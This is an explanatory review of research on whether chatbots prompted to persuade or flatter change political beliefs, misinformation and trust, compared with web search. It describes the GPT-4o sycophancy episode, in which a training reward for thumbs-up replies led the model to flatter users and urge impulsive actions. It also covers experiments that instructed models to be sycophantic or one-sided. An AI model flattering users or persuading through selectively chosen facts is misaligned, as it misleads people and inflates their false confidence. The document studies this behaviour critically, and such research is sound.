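# Do persuasive or sycophantic prompts change how chatbots affect political belief and misinformation?

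## Prompts, persuasion, sycophancy and the measurement of belief

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to what a person types. Somebody other than the user can give the model instructions before the conversation starts, so two people who ask the same model the same question may get quite different answers. These instructions might tell it to win users over to a political position, or to agree with whatever they already think. Researchers want to know whether people who talk to a chatbot with such instructions end up believing more false claims, holding more extreme views or trusting institutions less than people who use an ordinary chatbot or search the web.

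The first worries were about elections. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) recalled Cambridge Analytica, which scraped the data of 50 million Facebook users to target political advertising in 2016, and warned that language models could soon canvass voters on an unprecedented scale. The early trials it collected had mixed results. In one, messages from GPT-4 were more persuasive than those of political consultants, while in another, messages from Claude 3 Opus were no more persuasive than those of laypeople. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) considered the more everyday danger that a voter might ask an honest question and get a biased or invented answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* points out that a search engine at least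 returns a list of sources, while a chatbot gives one fluent reply.

Flattery by chatbots became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Staff saw the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the older version, which took about a day. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several training changes had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to like agreement.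 People who tried the update before its release had liked it too. A few expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

### What a system prompt is, and who writes it

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually can't see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own instructions first, then those of developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on the model), then those of users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI uses "system message" only for its own instructions and calls those from developers "developer messages". Researchers generally call either a "system prompt".

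In one example in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should, under OpenAI's rules, say no and argue against it. Without the developer's instruction, it would say that it had no opinion and offer several perspectives. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction but allows this behaviour, subject to its policies against some forms of deception. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a stricter commitment never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose.

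In an experiment, the researcher acts as the developer, writing the instruction and connecting the model to a survey page. The participant sees an ordinary chat window. The usual comparison is a default chatbot, meaning the same model without any added instruction to persuade or flatter, though it may have other instructions. Anthropic's apps, for example, open every conversation with a system prompt that, among other things, encourages Claude to discuss topics factually and objectively. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company revises this text from time to time and that the revisions do not apply to the API, the channel through which programmers connect to the model. A default chatbot in a study may therefore behave a little differently from the app on a participant's phone. Outsiders often cannot check how large the difference is because, as Lawfare observed, laboratories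 other than Anthropic keep their system prompts private.

Training changes the model itself. During reinforcement learning, one stage of training, engineers have the model write responses, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The changes persist in every later conversation without any instruction. Anthropic's models illustrate the contrast between training and system prompts. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values the company wants its model to have. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite an earlier version of the document, although it appeared nowhere in the system prompt. The constitution is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt for that model.

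In the GPT-4o episode, training caused the flattery, a new system prompt softened it within hours, and only a return to the older model removed it. Training also seems to affect persuasion more than prompting does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people and found that further training raised a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. A weak effect of prompting would therefore be little evidence of what a company could achieve by retraining its model. But prompts still deserve separate study because they take only a few sentences to write.

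### Two kinds of pressure

A persuasive prompt instructs the model to move the user towards a stance chosen in advance. A sycophantic prompt instructs it to agree with, defer to or praise the user, so the stance varies from user to user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describe sycophancy as excessive agreement, flattery or validation, which an experimenter can separate. They also show why agreement with the user's literal words is too narrow a test. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear the opposite, so a chatbot can contradict that statement and still flatter the user.

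Suppose we ask two people, Ruth and Colin, whether Britain should make net zero (an end to its net greenhouse emissions) a priority. Ruth doubts that climate change is much of a problem, and Colin doesn't share her doubt. Each talks to a chatbot prompted to argue for net zero and then, on another day, to one prompted to be sycophantic.

| | Persuader for net zero | Sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who doubts climate change | argues against her view | supports her doubts |
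| Colin, who does not | argues for his view | supports his concern |

The two chatbots push Ruth in opposite directions but push Colin in the same one. A transcript of Colin's conversation might not show which chatbot he had been talking to unless he changed his mind halfway through, when the sycophant would follow him and the persuader would not. If the persuader had been told to argue against net zero, the two chatbots would have agreed with each other when talking to Ruth instead. This overlap complicates experiments. Luettgau and colleagues assigned the persuader's stance at random, and it matched what the user already believed in half of the cases.

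In the following hypothetical example, a researcher who measured only average opinion would miss the sycophant's effect. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), Ruth starts at 2 and Colin at 6. If the persuader moves each of them up by one, to 3 and 7, their average rises from 4 to 5, while their average distance from the midpoint stays at 2. If the sycophant instead moves Ruth down to 1 and Colin up to 7, their average stays at 4, but their average distance from the midpoint grows from 2 to 3.

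### Four things to measure

So the choice of outcome can decide whether a study finds an effect. The chatbot experiments mostly measure four kinds.

| Outcome | What it captures | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation belief | agreement with a factual statement that the researchers classify as false | "Variation in solar activity is a major contributor to fluctuating global temperatures" |
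| Attitude | a position on what people should do or value | "The extra costs for sustainable food, energy and housing are not worth the benefits" |
| Extremity or certainty | distance of the attitude from the midpoint, or how sure the person is of it | How certain are you of your view on gun control? |
| Trust | confidence in politicians, experts or the media | "I TRUST experts to report accurate information about climate change" |

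The climate items come from Luettgau and colleagues' British questionnaire. The certainty question paraphrases one that Rathje, Ye and colleagues used in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). They asked people how much they supported gun control and, separately, how sure they were, as Iyer recounts in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025).

Beliefs can easily change without attitudes changing, and the reverse. Ruth could learn that the sun explains little of the recent warming and still think that green energy costs too much. A persuader that used only true facts could shift her attitude without giving her any false beliefs. Extremity is also distinct from the direction of an attitude. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, a person who moves from 3 to 5 has changed sides but is no more extreme than before. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust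 a chatbot more when it flatters them, but this is not the same as trusting politicians or scientists less, so institutional trust has to be measured with separate questions.

Certainty can also grow while accuracy stands still. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give a short proof. Picture a user who reasons faultlessly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After seeing some initial data *d₀* she gives every hypothesis *h* a probability *p(h | d₀)*, picks one hypothesis, *h\**, and mentions it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h\** and take its next example, *d₁*, from the real world. A sycophantic one produces an example of the sort that *h\** predicts, and she mistakes it for independent evidence. Averaged over all the hypotheses she might have picked and all the examples she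 might have received, her probabilities end up where they began:

E[ *p(h | d₀, d₁)* ] = *p(h | d₀)*

Such users, as a group, would get no closer to the truth, but each would grow more confident in her own guess because she keeps seeing examples that fit it. This would happen if she assumed that the chatbot chose its examples fairly, even if she were not biased or stubborn.

Batista and Griffiths then tested this on 557 people with a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received a new example from GPT-5.1. When the examples were random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When a system prompt told the model to confirm their guesses, 8.4% did. Participants using the default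 chatbot did no better, at 5.9%, and their confidence rose about as much as with the sycophantic prompt. The game has no political content, but the last result is a reason to read political studies carefully too. If a study finds that a sycophantic prompt and a default chatbot have the same effect on people, sycophancy may be harmless, or the default chatbot may also be flattering them.

### How an experiment detects a change

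The standard design is a randomised before-and-after experiment. Participants answer a questionnaire, talk to a randomly assigned chatbot, and answer the same questions again. Without random assignment, the comparison would mislead, because people who seek out a flattering chatbot probably differ from those who avoid one. The first questionnaire lets researchers measure how much each person's answers change. If average agreement with a false claim falls from 4.0 to 3.5 after a chat with a persuader, and from 4.0 to 3.6 after a chat with the default model, the persuasive prompt accounts for 0.1 of the 0.5-point fall and the conversation itself for the other 0.4.

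The measured effect of a persuasive chatbot depends on what the comparison group does. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), on college tuition for illegal immigrants, some participants chatted with a persuasive model, some watched a human advocate for 30 to 60 seconds, and some watched a video unrelated to politics. Researchers can compare the chatbot with the unrelated video to find out whether it persuades anyone at all. They need a default chatbot to measure what the instruction to persuade adds, and a search engine to find out whether people would have been better off looking things up themselves. A persuasive chatbot can easily have an effect compared with the unrelated video but none compared with a default chatbot or a search engine.

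Researchers should also run a manipulation check to confirm that the prompt changed what the chatbot wrote before they test whether it changed anybody's mind. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, verified that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and that their non-sycophantic model did not.

Studies report their results in different units. In the live experiment that Cheng and colleagues ran, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who used the other version. That gap is about 17% of the scale's six-point range, but the paper also reports it as a 25% increase over the other group's average rating. The 27% that Hackenburg and colleagues report for prompting is also a relative increase, so a conversation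 that would have moved opinion by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale would move it by 12.7.

Other studies divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. If attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. Dividing this way lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but it can also inflate a result when the people studied are like-minded. If their standard deviation were 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 standard deviations.

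A 95% credible interval shows how uncertain such an estimate is. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the effect lies inside the interval. Many papers instead report a confidence interval, which also shows how precise an estimate is but is defined by how often the method would capture the true value over repeated studies. To argue that an effect is negligible, researchers also need to choose beforehand the range around zero that would count as negligible, called the region of practical equivalence.

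Suppose a team decides to ignore any difference below 0.1 on the seven-point scale, so that its region runs from −0.1 to 0.1. A large trial estimates the effect of a prompt at 0.02, with a credible interval from −0.04 to 0.08. The whole interval lies within the region, so the team can call the effect negligible. A smaller trial produces the same estimate, but with an interval from −0.15 to 0.19. That result is compatible with no effect and also with one big enough to matter, so the team can't tell whether the effect is negligible. If the interval ran from 0.18 to 0.42, it would lie wholly outside the region, and the team could conclude that the prompt had an effect. Not all statisticians accept this rule; *The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* criticizes it and proposes a repair. Luettgau and colleagues set their region at ±0.05, measured in the units of their statistical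 model rather than points on the questionnaire.

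## Chatbots compared with ordinary web search

Luettgau and colleagues ran two trials in the UK. The first compared default chatbots with a search engine to see which left people better informed, and only the second used persuasive or sycophantic prompts. The comparison with search matters because if default chatbots already misinformed people, finding that prompted chatbots were no worse would offer little reassurance.

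### The first British trial

The researchers recruited 1,147 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants began by rating statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The researchers had eight true and eight false statements for each issue, and took the true ones from reports by think tanks of differing political leanings. One true statement was that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002, and one false statement was that violent crime has risen by more than half since 2010.

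Participants then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Afterwards they rated the statements again, including those on the two issues they had not researched. People's answers can change when they fill in the same questionnaire twice, and the ratings on the unresearched issues show how large that change is.

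The main outcome was political knowledge, the gap between a person's agreement with true statements and with false ones. The effect of research on that gap is a difference between two changes:

research effect = (gap after − gap before, researched issues) − (gap after − gap before, other issues)

Comparing the tools takes one more subtraction, the research effect for chatbots minus the research effect for search. The main estimates were as follows.

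| What the coefficient measures | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| How much more people agreed with true statements than with false ones overall | 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| How much research widened that gap | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| How much more it widened the gap with a chatbot than with search | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 |
| How much research moved people towards progressive opinions and away from conservative ones | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
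| How much larger that move was with a chatbot than with search | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 |

These numbers are log-odds, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier on the odds that an answer falls above any given point on the scale. The 0.67 means that those odds were about twice as high for a true statement as for a false one. Doing research multiplied that ratio by a further 1.3, while using a chatbot instead of a search engine multiplied it by only 1.02. Agreement with false statements fell while agreement with true ones rose, so people had not just become more likely to agree with everything. All three families of chatbot showed the same pattern.

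The interval for the comparison between tools is wider than the ±0.05 that the researchers had set as negligible. If research widened the gap by 0.26 on average, the interval is consistent with chatbot users having learned anywhere from about 30% less to about two thirds more than searchers. The trial is good evidence that chatbots do not leave people badly misinformed, but it could have missed a moderate difference between the tools.

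Some of the statements were also doubtful tests of knowledge. The researchers counted it as true that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy, but that is roughly their share of electricity, and their share of total energy is much smaller. They counted it as false that some scientists have claimed that lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some have claimed this. A participant who looked these up carefully could have lost marks for it. Such errors should not favour either tool, but they add noise that makes a small difference between the tools harder to see. Participants had also read the statements before they started their research, so they could look up the specific claims they would have to rate again, whereas a voter with a vague question about immigration has no such list.

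Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average to finish the two research tasks, about a tenth less than the 19.8 minutes searchers took.

Participants also rated political opinions, such as whether prisons should punish offenders or rehabilitate them. After researching an issue, they agreed more with progressive opinions on it and less with conservative ones. People who used a search engine moved just as far as those who used a chatbot, so the progressive or libertarian lean that researchers have often reported in language models does not seem to explain the shift on its own. Perhaps the facts themselves pushed people that way, or perhaps both tools lean. In the audit *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), bots sent neutrally worded queries to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and to Copilot and ChatGPT, before elections in the EU and the United States,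 and the title reports bias in both kinds of tool. The British trial can't show which explanation is right because it did not record a "correct" amount of movement for any opinion.

The participants were not typical voters. Fewer than 3% of people in the two trials were over 65, whereas people 65 and over made up nearly 23% of the nationally weighted survey that the same team ran after the 2024 election. About 45% of the participants used a chatbot at least once a week. People with less practice might phrase their questions worse or check the answers less, but the trials had few older people to test this on.

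### What searching does to belief

The finding that a chatbot does no worse than search is reassuring only if search informs people. Search did inform people in the British trial, but Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that searching can also make people believe false news.

The researchers ran five experiments with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day they took the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites across the political spectrum, and asked participants whether the central claim of each was true. In most of the experiments, participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers used their most common verdict as the correct answer. In two experiments, one group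 searched online before judging and another did not have to. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

The table shows the effect of searching, in percentage points. The last column is the effect on true articles minus the effect on false ones, which is close to what Luettgau and colleagues call political knowledge.

| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | True minus false |
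|---|---|---|---|
| 1: separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2: same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3: the same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4: articles about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5: separate groups, with search compulsory | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching increased belief in misinformation in every experiment. In the first, belief rose by 5.7 points, or 19%, which implies that about 30% of judgements were wrong without a search and about 36% with one. Belief in true articles rose even more in the first and fifth experiments, so the gap between belief in true and false articles would, on its own, have suggested that searching helped. The two small gains for true articles, in the second and fourth experiments, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

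People were also much more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed it to false.

To find out why, Aslett and colleagues had participants in the last experiment install a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Of those who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. False belief increased among people whose results contained a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not randomly assign the quality of the results, but the pattern fits the idea of a "data void", a topic on which the only pages a search engine can find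 come from the people spreading the story.

The words people typed made a large difference to whether searches returned unreliable sites. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article blamed lockdowns and vaccine mandates for an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered".

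Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how people's choice of narrow search terms limits what they learn. Prompting people to correct for this themselves had little effect. People revised their beliefs more when the researchers gave them a search engine or chatbot built to return broader results than they had asked for. So a search engine can confirm a user's assumptions without any instruction to flatter, just by answering a loaded question as it was worded.

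Searching can make people more sceptical of false claims. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after looking the subject up, with their average credibility rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants were already sceptical of the videos, and plenty of reliable material on Covid-19 was available by then. Reliable material was probably also easy to find in the British trial, since prison numbers and migration figures have official statistics and years of news coverage behind them, unlike a story that a fringe website published yesterday. The British result therefore applies best to long-running issues and does not establish that chatbots and search engines perform equally well on breaking news.

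### Other trials of chatbots against search

On established subjects, other researchers have mostly found what the British team found. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, gave Americans ChatGPT, Google Search or no help with questions about US crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from people with Google in learning or confidence. The study complements the British trial, which had no group without help and had to rely on unresearched issues instead.

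*Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) tested a newer model and also found little difference between chatbot and search users. The study assigned 194 people one of four topics, such as whether to ban bottled water or whether social media is good for society, and gave them either a GPT-5 mini chatbot or a search engine to research it. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Searchers came up with 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users with 2.77. When participants explained their own position in a few sentences, the two groups scored almost the same for reasoning, 2.85 and 2.82 out of 4. About two thirds of each group kept exactly the attitude they had started with, and the proportions who strengthened, weakened or reversed their attitude were similar in both groups.

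The result contradicted the researchers' prediction that chatbot users would do worse. But they had planned the sample to detect a moderate difference, so they could easily have missed a small one. Seven in ten participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and the topics were so familiar that many people had little left to learn about them.

In this experiment, chatbot users took longer than web search users, at 479 seconds against 329. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that the chatbot users may have found the conversation more engaging, or may just have had to read longer answers. Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots saved a modest amount of time, and *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed, with similar accuracy as long as the model was right. Whether a chatbot saves time seems to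 depend on the task.

Chatbots can inform people better than a conventional source when they have good material to draw on. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums, and gave others a conventional digital voter guide. The experiment ran around election day, and the chatbot improved people's ability to answer in-depth questions about the measures. A voter guide is not a search engine, but the experiment removes one of the usual worries about chatbots, because the developers chose the source material instead of letting the model draw on the open web.

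Jaidka and Furniturewala report a less favourable result from the United States and India in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*. They found that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial news than Google News. People who received GPT-4o's selection thought they had learned more, but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate information, particularly when a second chatbot helped them read the news. This was Meta's Llama 3.1, which the researchers had prompted to act as a tutor and supplied with the articles from either GPT-4o or Google News. The experiment is therefore mainly a warning about the news a chatbot retrieves, and is weaker evidence on whether talking to a chatbot is worse than searching.

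Equal scores on the British questionnaire may also hide a difference in how deeply people understand a subject. In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad and Yun describe experiments in which people learned about a subject from a language model or from web links and then wrote advice on it. Those who used the model wrote shorter and more generic advice. The difference remained when the researchers gave both groups identical facts, which suggests that people learn something from piecing the information together themselves.

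### Search tools that take a side

None of these chatbots was instructed to favour one political view. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, first compared a neutral chatbot with web search and then gave the chatbot an opinion. Their topics were universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) and student debt cancellation.

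In the first experiment, 115 Americans researched one of these topics and wrote a short essay. Every tool drew on the same 47 documents. The researchers classified each query by whether it favoured the participant's existing view. The share of queries in favour of that view exceeded the share against it by about 1 percentage point for web search and 15 to 16 points for GPT-4, whether or not GPT-4 cited its sources. People tended to write full, opinionated sentences to the chatbot and keywords to the search engine.

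These one-sided questions did not make the essays more one-sided or change people's attitudes, which hardly moved with either tool. The tools differed only when participants later read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, searchers agreed with the article on their own side 0.80 points more than with the opposing one, while for chatbot users the gap was 1.79 to 1.89 points. Only about 40 people used each tool, so the exact size of the difference between the tools is uncertain. The result suggests that an attitude questionnaire can miss an effect on how people respond to what they read next.

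In the second experiment, the researchers made versions of the chatbot that either supported or opposed the participant's existing views. The supportive version resembled a sycophantic chatbot, though it did not have to praise anyone.

| | Supportive chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries favouring the user's view, minus queries against it | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
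| Essay sentences favouring the user's view, minus sentences against it | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Movement further towards the user's existing side, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with a new article on the user's side, on a five-point scale | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The supportive chatbot had a large effect on what people asked, but its effect on their attitudes was small and, compared with the neutral version, fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The opposing chatbot made people's essays more balanced but not their questions. Participants noticed when the chatbot opposed their views, but they rated the supportive version as hardly more biased than the neutral one.

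These effects may not be due to the prompt alone. Sharma and colleagues changed the documents as well as the instructions, limiting the slanted chatbots to documents that were neutral or supported their slant. They also reused the neutral group from the first experiment instead of recruiting a new one, so participants were not randomly assigned to a neutral or slanted chatbot. The second experiment had no web-search group, so it could not test whether a slanted chatbot does worse than Google.

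In early tests with a very strong slant, the chatbot pushed opinions instead of answering the question, and people quickly lost interest. The researchers weakened the prompts to keep the tool usable. A company that wanted to influence its users through a search product would face the same problem, since people can leave.

### How search and chatbots have merged

Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots that did not search the web with a search engine that had no AI features. They point out that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries and that newer chatbots usually search the web. Neither side of their comparison therefore matches what most people use today.

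Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election, the Washington Post tested a new feature on its site that combined AI answers with ordinary search results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses the behaviour of 37,561 readers. Some saw only ordinary results, and others saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles. The paper reports that the AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse. This result concerns what people read, not what they believed, and every article came from one newspaper's archive, where data voids like those Aslett and colleagues studied are unlikely.

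*The Rise of AI Search* draws on 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. AI search gave less varied answers than traditional search in every category of information, and it linked to fewer highly credible sources and more sources of low credibility. Web access lets a chatbot answer questions about recent news, but it may also lead the chatbot into the same data voids (topics with few credible sources) as a person who pastes a headline into a search engine. The user might then find a summary less suspicious than a list of unfamiliar websites. Citations may not help much, because in a large experiment described in the same paper, adding links to AI search results made people trust them more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

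A summary can also influence opinion through its emphasis. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed some participants search results with an AI summary that stressed the benefits of something, and showed others a summary that stressed its harms. Among people with enough trust in AI, summaries that stressed benefits shifted attitudes and intentions compared with results that had no summary, and those that stressed harms shifted intentions and support for policies. A search engine with such a summary is therefore not a neutral baseline for judging a persuasive chatbot, because the summary may also change users' opinions.

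In a poll of 1,892 registered American voters, Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, but predicted that far more voters would come across AI answers while using Google. A trial that let its search group see AI summaries would probably find a smaller difference between chatbots and search than a trial that blocked them, but the smaller difference would not show whether either tool was accurate.

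The British team also cautions that it studied only one country, one election cycle, four issues and a handful of models, in short sessions. The UK AI Security Institute adds that models change with every release, so later ones may behave differently. The researchers also left out models known for a strong political slant and acknowledge that their results may underestimate how much a more biased chatbot could change people's beliefs.

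## The trial of persuasive and sycophantic prompts, and what its null result shows

In their second trial, Luettgau and colleagues kept the questionnaire and changed the chatbot. They recruited 1,711 people in the UK, gave them all GPT-4o for their research, and randomly assigned each person a version with a persuasive prompt, a version with a sycophantic prompt or the default chatbot. The prompts made little difference to what people learned. Research with a prompted chatbot widened the gap between agreement with true and with false statements by 0.03 more than research with the default one, with a 95% credible interval from −0.06 to 0.12. These are log-odds, the units in which research as a whole was worth 0.26 in the first trial. (The figures and prompts here are those of the revision of 19 September 2025. A third version followed on 21 November.)

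Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots increase political knowledge as much as internet search does "across issues, models, and prompting strategies". The UK AI Security Institute repeats this for persuasive prompts in its public summary, and thinks worries about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. The conclusion holds only if the prompts changed what GPT-4o wrote, the questionnaire could detect any resulting change in belief, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference that matters. The result must also carry over to search engines, which nobody in this trial used.

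### What the prompts told GPT-4o

The sycophantic prompt told GPT-4o that a user was about to research an issue and listed the user's answers to ten opinion items on it. It instructed GPT-4o to be "as sycophantic as possible" by appeasing the user, telling them what they seemed to want to hear and being as deferential as it could. It also described every user as an expert on the topic, regardless of what they knew.

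The ten items came from the questionnaire and formed five pairs of opposites, such as whether net zero should or should not be a priority. If Ruth, the climate doubter from the earlier example, had taken part, GPT-4o's prompt would have included her opinion that green energy cost too much. It would not have included her ratings of the factual statements, such as whether she blamed the sun for global warming. To flatter her false beliefs, GPT-4o would have had to guess them or wait for her to mention them.

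The persuasive prompt contained nothing about the user. It gave GPT-4o five opinion statements to argue for, either the progressive or the conservative half of the same ten, with equal probability. On criminal justice, GPT-4o had to argue either for harsher sentences and prisons that punish offenders, or for lighter sentences and prisons that rehabilitate them. The prompt then gave two versions of a truth constraint. GPT-4o could use any facts it liked as long as they were accurate, and it could use only logical arguments and true information, "without deceiving" the user.

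The trial did not test a persuasive chatbot that was allowed to lie. The persuasive prompt gave the chatbot a position to promote but told it not to lie, and the sycophantic prompt left it free to mislead people but gave it no position to promote. The null result on false beliefs is therefore weak evidence about what a persuasive chatbot would do if it were allowed to lie, which other researchers have tested directly.

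The truth constraint also did not guarantee that people would end up with accurate beliefs. Some of the opinion statements are really claims about facts. One immigration set included the claim that high immigration makes it harder for native-born people to find work, and the opposing set included the claim that it has a neutral or positive effect on the job market. Likewise, one criminal justice set included the claim that spending money on safer and more comfortable prisons would only encourage offending, and the opposing set included the claim that it would reduce crime in the long run. The claims in each pair can't both be right, but GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for one of them. It could comply with the constraint by choosing accurate facts that suited its side and leaving out the rest. A user might then form a false overall impression from true facts, and a questionnaire about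 specific statements could easily miss it.

The researchers found no evidence that dropout rates differed between the prompting techniques, so the null result is probably not due to annoyed participants quitting one group. Sharma and colleagues had found that people quickly lost interest in a chatbot with a very strong slant, but the British participants were paid to finish, and GPT-4o may have argued more gently.

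### Whether the prompts changed the replies

Luettgau and colleagues do not report a manipulation check on the chatbot's replies. Their statistical model includes a compliance-check score, but this appears to measure whether participants followed their instructions, not whether GPT-4o followed its own. The null result could therefore mean that the persuader and the sycophant wrote one-sided replies that people resisted, or that all three chatbots wrote much the same thing.

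The prompts were bluntly worded and probably changed the chatbots' answers at least somewhat, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompting could make models noticeably more persuasive. But the size of the change probably depended on what people asked. A chatbot has far less room to flatter or argue when somebody asks how many people are in prison than when somebody asks whether prisons are too soft. Participants may have asked many factual questions, because they had just read a list of factual statements and knew that they were taking part in research.

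*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes this as a general problem with chatbot experiments. Random assignment identifies the effect of being put in a group, but identifying the effect of the conversation that group was supposed to have requires further assumptions. In the paper's example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They would probably have very different conversations with it, and the traits that shaped those conversations might also affect their answers afterwards.

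In the British trial, 0.03 is therefore the average effect of giving people GPT-4o with one of these prompts and letting them ask what they like. This figure is useful for predicting what would happen if a company added the same prompt to a research tool, but it doesn't measure the effect of being flattered or hearing a one-sided case, because some participants may have experienced neither.

Other researchers have checked whether participants noticed the chatbot's stance. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot meant to agree or disagree with them, then said which it had mostly done. Most perceived the intended stance, but participants were less likely to recognise disagreement than agreement, particularly when the chatbot belonged to their own group. The paper suggests that the chatbots' respectful tone made their disagreement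 seem milder. The findings held when the analysis included only people who had clearly perceived the intended stance. However, those people may differ from the rest, so that analysis loses some of the protection of random assignment.

The British team could check its transcripts, if it kept them, by asking readers who did not know which prompt GPT-4o had received to judge which of the two opposing sets of opinions each conversation supported. The persuader's conversations should match its assigned stance, and the sycophant's should match the user's answers to the first questionnaire. If the default chatbot's conversations also tended to match what the user already thought, the trial would have compared the sycophant with another sycophantic chatbot. That may have happened in Batista and Griffiths' number game, where the default chatbot left people no better off than the sycophantic one.

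The team could also count the false claims each chatbot made. If the sycophantic chatbot made no more than the default one, we would have no reason to expect its users to believe more false statements. The null result would then reflect how GPT-4o carries out an instruction to flatter, and we would learn little from it about how people respond to flattery.

### How opposite effects cancel out

The trial could have produced an average close to zero even if the prompts changed the replies and the replies changed people's minds, because the persuader argued for each side about half the time.

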